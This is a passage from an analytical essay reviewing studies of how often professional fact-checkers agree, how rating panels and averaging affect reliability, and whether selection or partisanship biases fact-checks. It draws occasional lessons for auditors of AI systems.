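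An earlier draft had attracted more attention than the published paper. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52 and described this as much lower than social scientists would accept. The draft also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and headlines followed about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true.

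Poynter checked the draft's tables and found no claim that one organisation had rated fully true and the other fully false. Lim had put both sets of ratings on five-point scales and then divided each scale into true and false, counting Half True and Two Pinocchios as true. Four claims rated Mostly False by one organisation and Two Pinocchios by the other therefore counted as opposites, as did three rated Half True and Three Pinocchios. PolitiFact's editor objected that Two Pinocchios could correspond to either Half True or Mostly False.

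Poynter's objection accounts for about half of the cases. By Poynter's count, the draft contained 15 such pairs, seven of them a single step apart. The other eight must have been at least two steps apart, a substantial gap on a five-point scale. The Poynter article's writer disclosed that he had run a fact-checking site that used ratings.

Donald Trump's presidency produced a much larger set of shared claims, because the Post tried to record every false or misleading statement he made, in a database that eventually held 30,573 entries. For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023), Markowitz, Levine and colleagues had two people search the database for each of 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. An entry counted as a match if it shared a phrase of about two to five words with PolitiFact's entry, covered the same topic, and was dated within three days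 of it. The searchers agreed on 92.8% of the statements, with an alpha of 0.80.

The Post's database contained 77.4% of PolitiFact's statements. The overlap is high because the Post was trying to be comprehensive, but most of the Post's 30,573 entries have no PolitiFact counterpart. For President Biden's first 100 days, the Post covered 6 of PolitiFact's 11 statements.

Ratings of severity matched less well. Among the 109 statements rated by both organisations, the correlation between the Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter ratings was 0.45, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Statements rated Pants on Fire nearly always got the highest Pinocchio ratings, but the Pinocchios for Half True statements looked almost random. For example, the Post gave Four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated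 it Half True because he had once received a personal award for donating land.

Markowitz and colleagues concluded that the organisations agreed almost completely on whether statements were true or false, but their main sample could not have shown otherwise, because every statement on both lists was one that both organisations had faulted. The Post's database contained only statements with two to four Pinocchios, and the PolitiFact sample contained only those rated Half True or worse. The missing true statements may also have lowered the correlation for severity, because correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers only part of a scale.

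The study included two further checks that could have found a conflict. In the first, the researchers searched the Post's database for the exact wording of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one of them. But a statement's absence doesn't show that the Post thought it was true, because the Post may have missed it or recorded it in different words.

The second comparison used 100 PolitiFact checks drawn at random from all six ratings. Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours, had checked 8 of the same claims, and FactCheck.org had checked 21, including those 8. Neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a claim was true or false. This is better evidence, though PolitiFact had rated only three of the shared claims True or Mostly True. Even with no conflicts in 21 claims, the underlying rate of conflict could be as high as about 13% at the 95%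 confidence level.

### Explaining disagreements after the fact

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim of agreement between fact-checkers, in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and used a program to match them. The program scored each pair of claims by the words they shared, giving more weight to rare words, and accepted pairs scoring at least 0.5 out of 1. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims.

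Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating in 521 of the 749 pairs (69.6%). Merging True with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False, raised this only to 74.2%. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs, sorted them by the cause of the disagreement, and concluded that only one was a real contradiction. The table gives their counts and a running agreement rate calculated from them.

| Cause of the difference | Pairs | Agreement after also allowing for this cause |
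|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 521 of 749 (69.6%) |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | 521 of 692 (75.3%) |
| Snopes has a finer set of ratings | 98 | 619 of 692 (89.5%) |
| The checks were done at different times | 13 | 632 of 692 (91.3%) |
| The organisations focused on different things | 59 | 691 of 692 (99.9%) |
| Contradiction | 1 | |

Some of these adjustments are more convincing than others. The 57 mismatched pairs clearly don't belong in the comparison. In one of them, Snopes rated True a claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while PolitiFact rated False a claim that only one did. The verdicts are compatible, and the software paired the claims only because they used similar words.

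But the researchers looked for mismatches only among the 228 pairs that disagreed, where they found that a quarter were mismatched. Some of the 521 agreements are probably accidental too, since two unrelated claims can easily get the same rating when most ratings are False. On the test data the researchers used to tune the program, a quarter of the pairs it accepted were wrong. If the agreements contain mismatches at the same rate, about 130 of them should also be removed, leaving 391 agreements among 562 true matches, which is 70% again.

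The 98 pairs attributed to rating scales are harder to judge. Alongside its scale from True to False, Snopes uses labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which have no equivalents at PolitiFact. If Snopes labels a photograph Miscaptioned and PolitiFact rates the claim about it False, they probably agree. But different labels can also hide a disagreement, and a reader of the two verdicts has to work out whether there is one.

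One of the 13 differences in timing involved a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it Unproven, and three days later PolitiFact rated it False. More evidence may have emerged in between, but PolitiFact has no Unproven rating, so it might have chosen False even if it had published on the same day as Snopes.

The case for excusing the 59 differences in focus is the weakest. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a spending bill had raised the budgets for members' offices. Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009. They disagreed about whether the office budgets gave the claim an element of truth, which is the kind of question a rating scale is meant to settle. If these pairs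 count as disagreements, agreement is about 91%, even after every other adjustment.

The researchers accepted only one contradiction, and it was also about meaning. Ben Carson, a politician, had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. A later claim was that he had said this about illegal immigrants who voted. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could mean any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

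The procedure made it easy to explain away disagreements, because the researchers knew that each pair disagreed when they looked for a cause, and they drew their categories from the same cases they were sorting. As precautions, two people independently checked whether the claims matched, and all the authors reviewed the causes and discussed them until they agreed. But nobody searched the 521 agreements for hidden disagreements, such as two False ratings that rested on incompatible evidence.

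A fairer test would mix agreeing and disagreeing pairs and have people decide whether the claims match before they see the ratings. The researchers would also decide in advance which ratings count as equivalent. AI auditors who compare their results will need similar precautions, because two test setups always differ in some way, and anyone could use one of those differences to explain away a conflict.

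### Larger collections and newer data

The only comparison here from outside the United States concerns Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Lelo examined 600 fact-checks from five Brazilian organisations. Altuncu and colleagues report that 142 of them overlapped and that 97 of those (68%) had an agreed verdict.

Their own FACTors dataset, released in 2025, offers far more material, with 7,327 fact-checks of 2,977 claims that more than one organisation investigated. A language model converted each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers treated claims as identical if their lists were similar enough. They set the similarity threshold so that 95% of the matches in a hand-labelled sample were correct. They did not check the final matches by hand, and they expect some false matches and some missed ones.

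Anyone using FACTors to measure agreement would also have to allow for errors in the ratings. The researchers converted every verdict to one of six labels. For about 39% of the dataset, a model chose the label from the text, and in testing it was right 85% of the time. If two organisations agreed on every claim and the model labelled both verdicts with independent errors, both labels would be right only 72% of the time. Perfect agreement could therefore look much like the rates found by Lim and by Lee and colleagues. FACTors also lacks the Post's fact-checks, which were behind a paywall.

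The Washington Post abandoned its Fact Checker after Kessler left, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026). The most closely studied pair of organisations will therefore produce no new data.

*Fact-check?* cites a recent study in which the chatbot Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time on 188 social media posts. This is evidence about Grok's verdicts more than about the consistency of fact-checkers.

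*VeriTaS* (2026), a dataset for testing automated fact-checkers, is more useful here because it tries to make different rating systems comparable. To separate the judgements that a single label combines, its authors divide each verdict into four questions:

- Is the image or video authentic?
- Does the claim put it in its proper context?
- Is the claim true?
- Does missing context create a false impression?

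AI models read the fact-checking articles and answer the four questions. For the congressional pay claim, this method might show that Snopes and PolitiFact agreed about the salaries and differed only about the context. Fact-checkers could also answer the questions themselves, so no one would have to guess what a label meant.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two organisations can disagree about which claims to check, how to word them, which rating to give, and what the facts are. The studies include these disagreements in different proportions, and each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

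Selection accounts for most of the difference between organisations' published work. Snopes and PolitiFact each shared less than 7% of their claims with the other, and overlapping checks make up about 6% of FACTors. Different aims explain some of this. Snopes follows its readers' interests, for example, while FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance. (A later section considers whether politics also plays a part.)

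When fact-checkers select different claims, their verdicts don't conflict, but agreement rates can cover only the claims they both checked. Two organisations are most likely to check the same claim when it is prominent and looks doubtful to both. We can't tell from these studies whether they would agree as often on claims that only one of them chose. Readers would have the same difficulty comparing AI audits if each auditor picked its own claims from a system card.

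Fact-checkers' wording differs because they usually summarise a claim before rating it. The summary can change the number at issue, as with the Capitol deaths, or remove a comparison, as with Palin and the oil producers. Auditors can avoid much of this by quoting the developer's claim exactly and publishing their interpretation of it before they start testing.

Ratings differ partly because the labels differ and partly because people apply them more or less strictly. A conversion table can help with the labels, but strictness is harder to deal with because it varies even between people who use the same labels. Experts who judged the same claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, reached an alpha of only 0.39, and they differed mostly over how strictly to apply the standard.

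The claim-by-claim studies found very few cases in which two fact-checkers read a claim the same way but reached opposite conclusions about the facts. That is encouraging, but the studies were not well suited to finding such cases, because both organisations thought most of the shared claims were wrong and they may have influenced each other. The American Press Institute notes that fact-checkers often link to and cite one another's work. For example, PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one from Snopes.

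The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they count agreement differently. Lim found the same rating on 64% of shared claims, and Lee and colleagues found it on 70% before making any adjustments. Lelo's figure of 68% is similar, although "agreed" may not have meant an identical rating in that study. Rates above 90% appear only when researchers ask whether both organisations found some fault, or when they excuse differences after reading them. Agreement may also depend on the kind of claim. Amazeen suggested to Poynter that fact-checkers might be less consistent on other political messages than on advertisements.

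## Experiments in which several fact-checkers rate the same items

In these experiments, a researcher hires several fact-checkers, gives them all the same list of items, and keeps them from seeing one another's ratings. The list can include true items and items that no newsroom would have picked, whereas researchers who compare published verdicts can use only the claims that two organisations both chose to check, most of which looked false to both. The fact-checkers all use the same rating scale at about the same time, so nobody has to match claims or convert ratings afterwards.

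Most of these experiments were designed to study the public and used professional verdicts for comparison. The professionals agreed with one another far less than published fact-checks do in some studies, which report near-total agreement.

### Three fact-checkers and 207 articles

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, studied whether ordinary people could do some of the checking that social media companies pay professionals to do. Facebook gave them 796 links to articles its algorithms had selected, for example because they were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. The researchers dropped dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

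The researchers then hired three fact-checkers through the freelancing site Upwork, where they had logged more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking between them. The fact-checkers practised on 20 of the articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and discussed their larger disagreements with the researchers, who judged that these were reasoned differences, not misunderstandings or sloppy work. The fact-checkers researched the other 187 articles without discussing them with one another.

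The three fact-checkers rated each article True, Misleading, False or Not sure. They also answered seven questions on seven-point scales, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased the article was, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score. All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three chose different categories for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. When only two of the three agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so pairs of fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of articles on average (49.3 + 42.0/3), almost the same as the 64% that Lim found for PolitiFact and The Washington Post.

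The correlations between the three pairs of fact-checkers averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so the middle one must also have been close to 0.53. Two of the fact-checkers therefore agreed closely with each other, and the third agreed much less with either. With only three fact-checkers, replacing one could change the result a good deal. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one fact-checker had scored every article exactly two points lower than another, their correlation would still have been 1.

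The fact-checkers agreed less on the 109 political articles (a correlation of 0.56) than on the other 98 (0.69). Political articles may be harder to check, or the fact-checkers' own politics may have affected their scores, but these figures can't separate the two explanations.

Other panels have produced similar results. For *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues recruited four journalists who had just finished a selective mid-career fellowship. The journalists rated how misleading 368 articles were, including nearly all of those in Allen's study, and the correlation between two journalists' ratings averaged 0.65. On the articles that both panels rated, the panels' average scores had a correlation of 0.81.

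The newest figures come from a 2026 study by Renault and colleagues, which *Fact-check?* summarises. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts on X and agreed 59.3% of the time. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, reported 64.0% agreement on 100 posts. The difference could be due to chance alone, because the samples are small.

### Lay groups as a benchmark

For the other half of their experiment, Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 articles, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of the participants saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. The researchers simulated politically balanced groups by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random and averaging their scores.

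When people could see the publisher, the ratings of groups of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which was not significantly different from the correlation of 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. Groups of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. Without the publisher's name, groups needed 12 people to reach 0.57.

This does not show that 22 people glancing at a headline can outperform a professional who has researched the article, because the comparison is uneven, as Resnick and colleagues point out. Allen's team compared the lay groups with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one colleague. An average is easier to predict because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the three fact-checkers were interchangeable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would correspond to about 0.57 with any one of them.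 In the even comparison, reported in the appendix to Allen's study, the lay groups did slightly worse than a single fact-checker.

In their own experiment, Resnick and colleagues scored every panel, lay or professional, on how well it predicted the ratings of one journalist outside the panel. About eight lay people who had opened the article without doing any research predicted those ratings as well as one journalist did, but even 54 of them could not match a panel of two journalists. When the lay raters had to search for evidence first, about 15 of them matched a panel of three journalists. Searching may not explain all of this improvement, because more recruits dropped out or failed the entry test in that condition, and those who remained may have been more diligent.

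*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about lay groups. Participants judged 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that the most common answer in a randomly chosen or politically balanced group matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time.

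Sanderson and Tucker suggest that the studies differ partly because many of Allen's articles were months or years old, so the facts were better established, and because some came from mainstream publishers. Resnick and colleagues, using slightly different figures from the same study (62% and 69%), calculated that chance could also easily produce a gap of that size with only 135 articles.

None of these comparisons measures how often lay groups are right, because the researchers scored the groups against the fact-checkers' opinions. A group that shared the fact-checkers' errors would score higher than one that avoided them. A group could also match the fact-checkers without knowing anything about the claims, for instance by giving lower ratings to articles from publishers with a poor reputation. Allen's accuracy score includes answers about whether an article was objective and unbiased, which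 is separate from whether its claims were true.

Lay groups were also least useful on articles that fact-checkers disagreed about, where a second opinion would have been most valuable. Allen and colleagues tested how often a group of 26 laypeople scored an article that most fact-checkers had called True above one without such a majority. The groups did so at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they had disagreed.

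The same caution applies when researchers use human agreement as a benchmark for an AI model. In Renault's study, Grok matched a fact-checker nearly as often as the fact-checkers matched one another. This doesn't mean Grok is as accurate as they are, because Grok and the fact-checkers could be making different mistakes.

### What happens when contested verdicts are removed

If fact-checkers disagree this much, a study that treats their majority verdict as the truth may get a different result when it leaves out items on which the vote was close. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, they found that searching online about false or misleading articles made people more likely to believe them. In the first, encouraging participants to search raised the share of such articles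 that they rated true by 5.7 percentage points.

Most participants saw the articles within two or three days of publication, before organisations such as PolitiFact were likely to have checked them. The researchers therefore hired six professional fact-checkers from national media organisations, at $10 an article, and a different six for the last two experiments. Usually five of them rated each article as either true, false/misleading, or impossible to determine, and the researchers used the most common rating. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.42, which Aslett and colleagues call "quite low".

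The researchers then repeated their analyses using only articles whose verdict had a "robust mode", meaning that it would have stayed the same if any one fact-checker had answered differently. In a panel of five, a 4–1 verdict qualifies because one changed answer would still leave a majority of at least 3–2, but a 3–2 verdict does not because one changed answer could reverse it.

Without the contested articles, searching still appeared to increase belief in false articles, but some of the results were no longer statistically significant. Two of the four studies in this check lost significance when participants chose between categories, and one did when they used a seven-point scale. The count for the seven-point scale may overstate the effect of removing the articles, because the first study's result on that scale was not significant even with every article included.

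Any effect is harder to detect when a study has fewer articles, so some loss of significance is expected. But the effect also seemed weaker for the articles that fact-checkers most agreed were false. Aslett and colleagues suggest that searching may be especially unhelpful when the truth is hard to establish. Another possibility is that some of the contested verdicts were wrong. If the fact-checkers split 3–2, a participant who searches and then rates the article true agrees with two of the five professionals, yet the study counts this as believing misinformation.

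An auditor with several ratings for each item could easily run the same check. If a model's rate of harmful answers changed a lot when the auditor left out the 3–2 verdicts, readers would know that the rate depended on a few items on which the raters were closely split.

### How much averaging helps

One remedy for disagreement is to average the scores of more raters. Suppose each score combines something all the fact-checkers share with a random error of the rater's own. If two fact-checkers' scores have a correlation of 0.62, the shared part accounts for 62% of the variation in each person's scores, and error accounts for the other 38%. Averaging three people's scores leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the error variance by three, to about 12.7% of the original variation. The shared part is then 62 / (62 + 12.7), or about 83%, of the variation in the averaged scores.

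Charles Spearman and William Brown published the general formula in 1910:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between pairs of raters. The formula gives the expected correlation between the panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size drawn from the same pool of raters. The table shows the results for the correlations from Allen's study.

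| Raters | Political articles (r = 0.56) | All articles (r = 0.62) | Other articles (r = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The first few raters help most. Going from one rater to three adds 0.21 across all articles, while going from three to eight adds 0.10. Harder material needs more raters. Reaching 0.90 would take about seven raters for political articles and about four for the others.

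The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Allen's three fact-checkers were not fully interchangeable, since one differed from the other two. The formula applies to averages of numerical scores, not to majority votes between categories such as True and Misleading. The value of r has to come from similar items, because raters agree more easily on a list that mixes obvious truths with obvious falsehoods.

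Even so, the formula fits the data from Resnick and colleagues well. It implies a correlation of about 0.72 between the ratings of a panel of two journalists and those of another journalist, and about 0.74 for a panel of three. The actual figures were 0.70 and 0.73. For lay raters who searched for evidence, the correlation was 0.47 between two individuals and 0.94 between the averages of two groups of 18, exactly as the formula predicts. Averaging had a similar effect in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), which compared students with Upwork workers on the credibility of 50 articles. The correlation was about 0.4 between one student and one worker, but about 0.9 between groups of 15 or more.

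Averaging does not remove errors that the raters share. Resnick and colleagues describe each judgement as the sum of the truth, an offset common to the rater's group, and the rater's own noise. The formula treats the first two as a single shared part, so a bias common to every rater counts towards reliability. Suppose an article deserves a 5 on a seven-point accuracy scale, but all the fact-checkers rely on the same faulty record and score it around 3. A panel of three will average about 3 and a panel of eight will average even closer to 3, so the larger panel's score is more reliable but still about two points too low.

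Resnick's lay raters are a real example of group offsets. The average ratings of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94, but those of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at only 0.88. Adding more people to each group would make its average less noisy but would not remove a systematic difference between the two sides. We also can't tell from the ratings which side was closer to the truth.

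The way an experiment supplies evidence can also lead raters to make the same mistakes. In one condition of Resnick's experiment, lay raters reviewed links that earlier participants had found, instead of searching for themselves. They agreed with one another more than raters who did their own searches did, but averages of five or more of their ratings were worse at predicting a journalist's judgment. Resnick and colleagues suspect that these raters made the same mistakes because they looked at the same links.

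### How the experiments differ from newsroom work

Newsrooms can choose what to check, and research cited by *Fact-check?* found that fact-checkers select claims partly by whether they are checkable and whether evidence is available. The fact-checkers hired for these experiments had to rate a list of articles that someone else had chosen. One of Resnick's four journalists said there was not enough information to judge 54 of the 368 articles. For 16 of the 155 articles in one batch from Aslett and colleagues, the fact-checkers' most common answer was that they could not determine the truth. A newsroom would probably have dropped many of these articles, which would have raised its agreement rate.

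The experiments also used whole articles, and the raters had to identify each article's central claim themselves, so two fact-checkers could disagree because they had picked different claims. In a newsroom, a reporter and an editor can agree on the wording of a claim before anyone rates it.

Hired raters also had less time and fewer ways to investigate. Sanderson and Tucker note that their fact-checkers used only internet research because the usual process, which can include calling original sources, would have cost too much. They expect fuller investigations would have produced more agreement. That seems likely where disagreement came from missing evidence, but less so where fact-checkers had the same evidence and disagreed about whether it made an article misleading.

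Finally, the experiments measured what individuals concluded before any discussion, whereas PolitiFact's editors confer and publish a joint verdict. A team's verdicts may well be more reliable than those of its individual members, but the Spearman–Brown formula can't be used to estimate by how much, because the editors' errors are not independent. To find out, researchers would have to give the same claims to two complete newsroom teams, and none of these experiments did that.

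Like newsrooms, auditors can confer and may have weeks for their work. But an auditor who must assess every safety claim in a system card cannot drop the ones that are hard to check, just as the hired fact-checkers could not. For that kind of audit, the modest agreement in these experiments may be a better guide to how often auditors will agree than the agreement between published fact-checks.

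## Evidence on selection and political bias

Researchers chose what the fact-checkers rated in the rating experiments, but newsrooms choose their own claims. Those choices can make one party look less honest than another even if every verdict is correct. High agreement between fact-checkers would not reveal this effect or a shared political outlook.

### The dispute over method

Uscinski and Butler (2013) made the best-known academic case against fact-checking in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. One of their complaints was that if a newsroom picks statements without a systematic rule, its ratings may give a false impression of how honest a politician is overall.

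Uscinski and Butler also objected to the way fact-checkers merge claims. A politician's statement may contain five factual claims, some true and some false, and a single rating of Half True could lead readers to think that each of the five is half true. They did not want fact-checkers to split every statement, because claims sometimes make sense only together. But people can reasonably dispute which context matters, so the two concluded that the decision to split or merge is highly subjective.

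Uscinski and Butler's third complaint was that fact-checkers treat ambiguous matters as settled. Some had rated predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events took place, and others had ruled on disputed questions of cause and effect. Uscinski and Butler attributed these habits to an unstated assumption that facts need no interpretation and so cannot be the subject of genuine political debate.

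Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the critics also had a selection problem, because they took examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. She argued that fact-checkers aim to inform people about particular claims, not to establish who lies most, and pointed to how often they agree. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that she had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or contested causes.

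Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers is evidence of reliability but not of validity. Amazeen's answer on selection works for a single fact-check but not for totals of a politician's ratings, although Graves counts tracking a speaker's record among the benefits of rating scales.

Researchers can count how often fact-checkers merge claims or rate uncheckable ones. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) drew 66 PolitiFact checks at random from each year between 2007 and 2019. Of the 846 that used the Truth-O-Meter, 279 (33%) put more than one claim under a single rating, and 92 (11%) rated a claim that the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague statement. The 33% figure may be too high, because it includes checks that quoted several claims but rated only one.

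The two researchers agreed closely on which checks merged claims (alpha 0.92) but less closely on which claims were uncheckable (0.70). They sometimes agreed that a claim was uncheckable but disagreed about why. So even with written definitions, careful raters differ on where to draw the line between fact and opinion.

AI auditors could easily make the same mistakes. A verdict that a model is "safe to release" combines claims about biology, hacking and manipulation, so readers cannot tell which has the weakest support. A developer's claim that its safeguards will withstand future attacks is a prediction, so an auditor can report how the safeguards performed against particular attacks but cannot yet call the claim true.

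### One imbalance with three possible causes

Suppose a fact-checker publishes checks of 100 claims from each of two parties, rating 60 of Party A's claims False and 40 of Party B's. The table gives three hypothetical explanations, each of which would produce those ratings.

| Explanation | False share of all the party's claims (A / B) | False claims among the 100 checked (A / B) | Claims rated False (A / B) |
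|---|---|---|---|
| Party A is less honest | 60% / 40% | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Biased selection | 20% / 20% | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Biased rating | 40% / 40% | 40 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

In the first case, the fact-checker picks claims at random and rates them correctly. In the second, the parties are equally honest and every rating is correct, but the fact-checker looks harder for Party A's falsehoods. In the third, the fact-checker picks claims at random but rates 20 of Party A's true claims False.

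Readers see only the last column, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. Equal totals would not prove fairness, since a fact-checker could produce them by being lenient to the less honest party. Researchers would need a random sample of everything the politicians said, and raters who did not know which party each claim came from, to separate the explanations.

Selection can greatly affect the totals. In the collections of fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 that yielded 749 matched pairs, 28.65% of Snopes's verdicts were true, compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. Snopes investigates whatever its readers are curious about, including rumours that turn out to be correct, while PolitiFact mostly checks politicians, so the gap does not mean that the people Snopes checks are more honest.

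Failure rates in AI audits depend on selection in the same way. An auditor who looks for a model's weaknesses will record more failures than one who samples ordinary requests. If the auditor looks harder for weaknesses in one developer's model than in another's, the first model will look more dangerous even if the two are equally safe.

### Partisan imbalance in three countries

American fact-checkers rate Republicans' claims false much more often than Democrats', according to earlier research cited by García-Marín, Rubio-Jordán and Salvat-Martinrey (2023) in *Chequeando al fact-checker*. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, report that fact-checkers also scrutinise Republicans more. They use a mathematical model to work out what one can infer about fact-checkers' motives from such a pattern. In the model, two politicians each make a claim, true or false, and the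 fact-checker can investigate only one.

A fact-checker hostile to Republicans might rank each party's statements from most to least suspicious and check further down the Republican list. The extra statements checked would be less suspicious, so the share of Republican claims found false should fall. A higher share is therefore evidence against this kind of bias, though the fact-checker could still be biased in other ways, such as by skipping Republicans' true statements.

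*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PolitiFact checks Republicans more than Democrats. It covered every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, whereas earlier studies had often covered only politicians who had been checked. Members were checked an average of 0.38 times a year, and most were never checked in that period. After adjusting for prominence, social media activity and the quality of the material members shared, Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more.

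Prominence mattered far more than party in how often members of Congress were fact-checked. Congressional leaders received about two extra checks a year, and a fifth of the members received 90% of all checks. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than the delegations of 22 states combined.

The result is good evidence against a large partisan gap in how often PolitiFact checks members of Congress. It doesn't rule out a modest one, because 0.16 extra checks is large relative to the average of 0.38. The study also leaves out presidents, and it doesn't examine PolitiFact's ratings or which of a member's statements PolitiFact chose to check. A fact-checker could check both parties equally often but choose one party's mistakes and the other's accurate statements.

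AI auditors may also focus on the best-known models and the most publicised dangers, leaving smaller developers largely unexamined. Greene and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers also check randomly chosen politicians, and record which statements they considered and whether each was checkable. An auditor could likewise add randomly chosen tests and publish a list of the tests it considered but did not run.

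A French study is better designed to detect biased selection. In *Both Judge and Party?*, Louis-Sidois (2025) collected the articles that the country's six main general-interest fact-checkers published up to July 2021. All six promise to be non-partisan, but they belong to media outlets with their own political slants. Each was less likely to check people and organisations whose politics matched its outlet's.

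The six fact-checkers could choose from the same politicians, so differences in the politicians' honesty cannot easily explain why their choices differed. The comparison does not show which of the six, if any, chose neutrally. But it gives some support to Uscinski's argument by suggesting that fact-checkers' choices can follow their outlets' politics even when the fact-checkers have promised neutrality. Similarly, an auditor with ties to one AI developer might test a rival's models more often without falsifying any results.

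Two research teams studied the Spanish fact-checker Newtral and reached different conclusions. In *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues (2023) analysed all 313 checks of politicians that Newtral published on its website in its first year, from October 2018 to October 2019. The table leaves out 22 checks of smaller parties.

| Party | Position | Checks | Rated True | Rated False |
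|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSOE | Socialist, in government | 87 | 31% | 33% |
| Podemos | Far left | 30 | 30% | 43% |
| Partido Popular | Conservative | 115 | 17% | 53% |
| Ciudadanos | Liberal, centre-right | 41 | 10% | 54% |
| Vox | Radical right | 18 | 6% | 72% |

Newtral gave all three right-wing parties significantly worse ratings than PSOE. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the speaker's sex and for whether the fact-checker had used statistics as evidence. They would call the gap a sign of bias only on the assumptions that the mainstream parties were equally accurate and that Newtral applied a well-defined method consistently. They took the first assumption for granted and examined the second by interviewing seven journalists who had written nearly 70% of the checks.

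The journalists interviewed described few firm rules. They disagreed about whether a report from a campaign group was good enough evidence, and about whether a politician's intentions should change a rating from Misleading to False. One said that "you're always looking for the lie". A senior editor made the final decision on which checks to publish and what rating to give.

Fernández-Roldán and colleagues concluded that the verdicts reflected loose journalistic decisions more than statistical bias, though they thought some bias in selection was likely. Random inconsistency alone would rarely produce such a large gap between PSOE and the Partido Popular. But the interviews suggest another possible cause, which is that Newtral's staff divided the parties, or the left and right, among themselves during election campaigns. If the people covering the right happened to be stricter, their habits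 would have produced a party gap without anyone favouring a party.

An audit firm that assigned one team to each developer would run the same risk. The firm could avoid this by giving every grader a mix of answers from different developers' models, with the names removed.

García-Marín and colleagues sampled 268 of Newtral's checks from its first four years. They found no significant differences between parties in the verdicts, the kinds of evidence or the number of sources, but Newtral had checked the Partido Popular more than other parties. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The second covered a longer period with a slightly smaller sample, so it may have missed a gap that existed in the first year, or the gap may have narrowed later. García-Marín's team also cites a study from Colombia that found no partisan bias in verdicts, so the American pattern is not universal.

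The broadest analysis covers the 39 organisations in the FACTors dataset, but it is the weakest evidence. Altuncu and colleagues ran the text of every fact-check through a language model trained to classify writing as left, centre or right, then averaged the results for each organisation. More organisations leaned left than right, though a substantial number leaned right. The researchers call the scores "not decisive".

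The classifier classifies an article by its wording, not by the fairness of its verdict. A fact-check that debunks a right-wing claim has to quote or describe it, and the classifier might respond to those words or to the rebuttal. The researchers also did not report testing it on fact-checks whose political leaning people had judged by hand. An auditor who uses an LLM judge needs to run such a test first, because the judge may respond to an answer's topic instead of its safety.

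### When expert opinion changes

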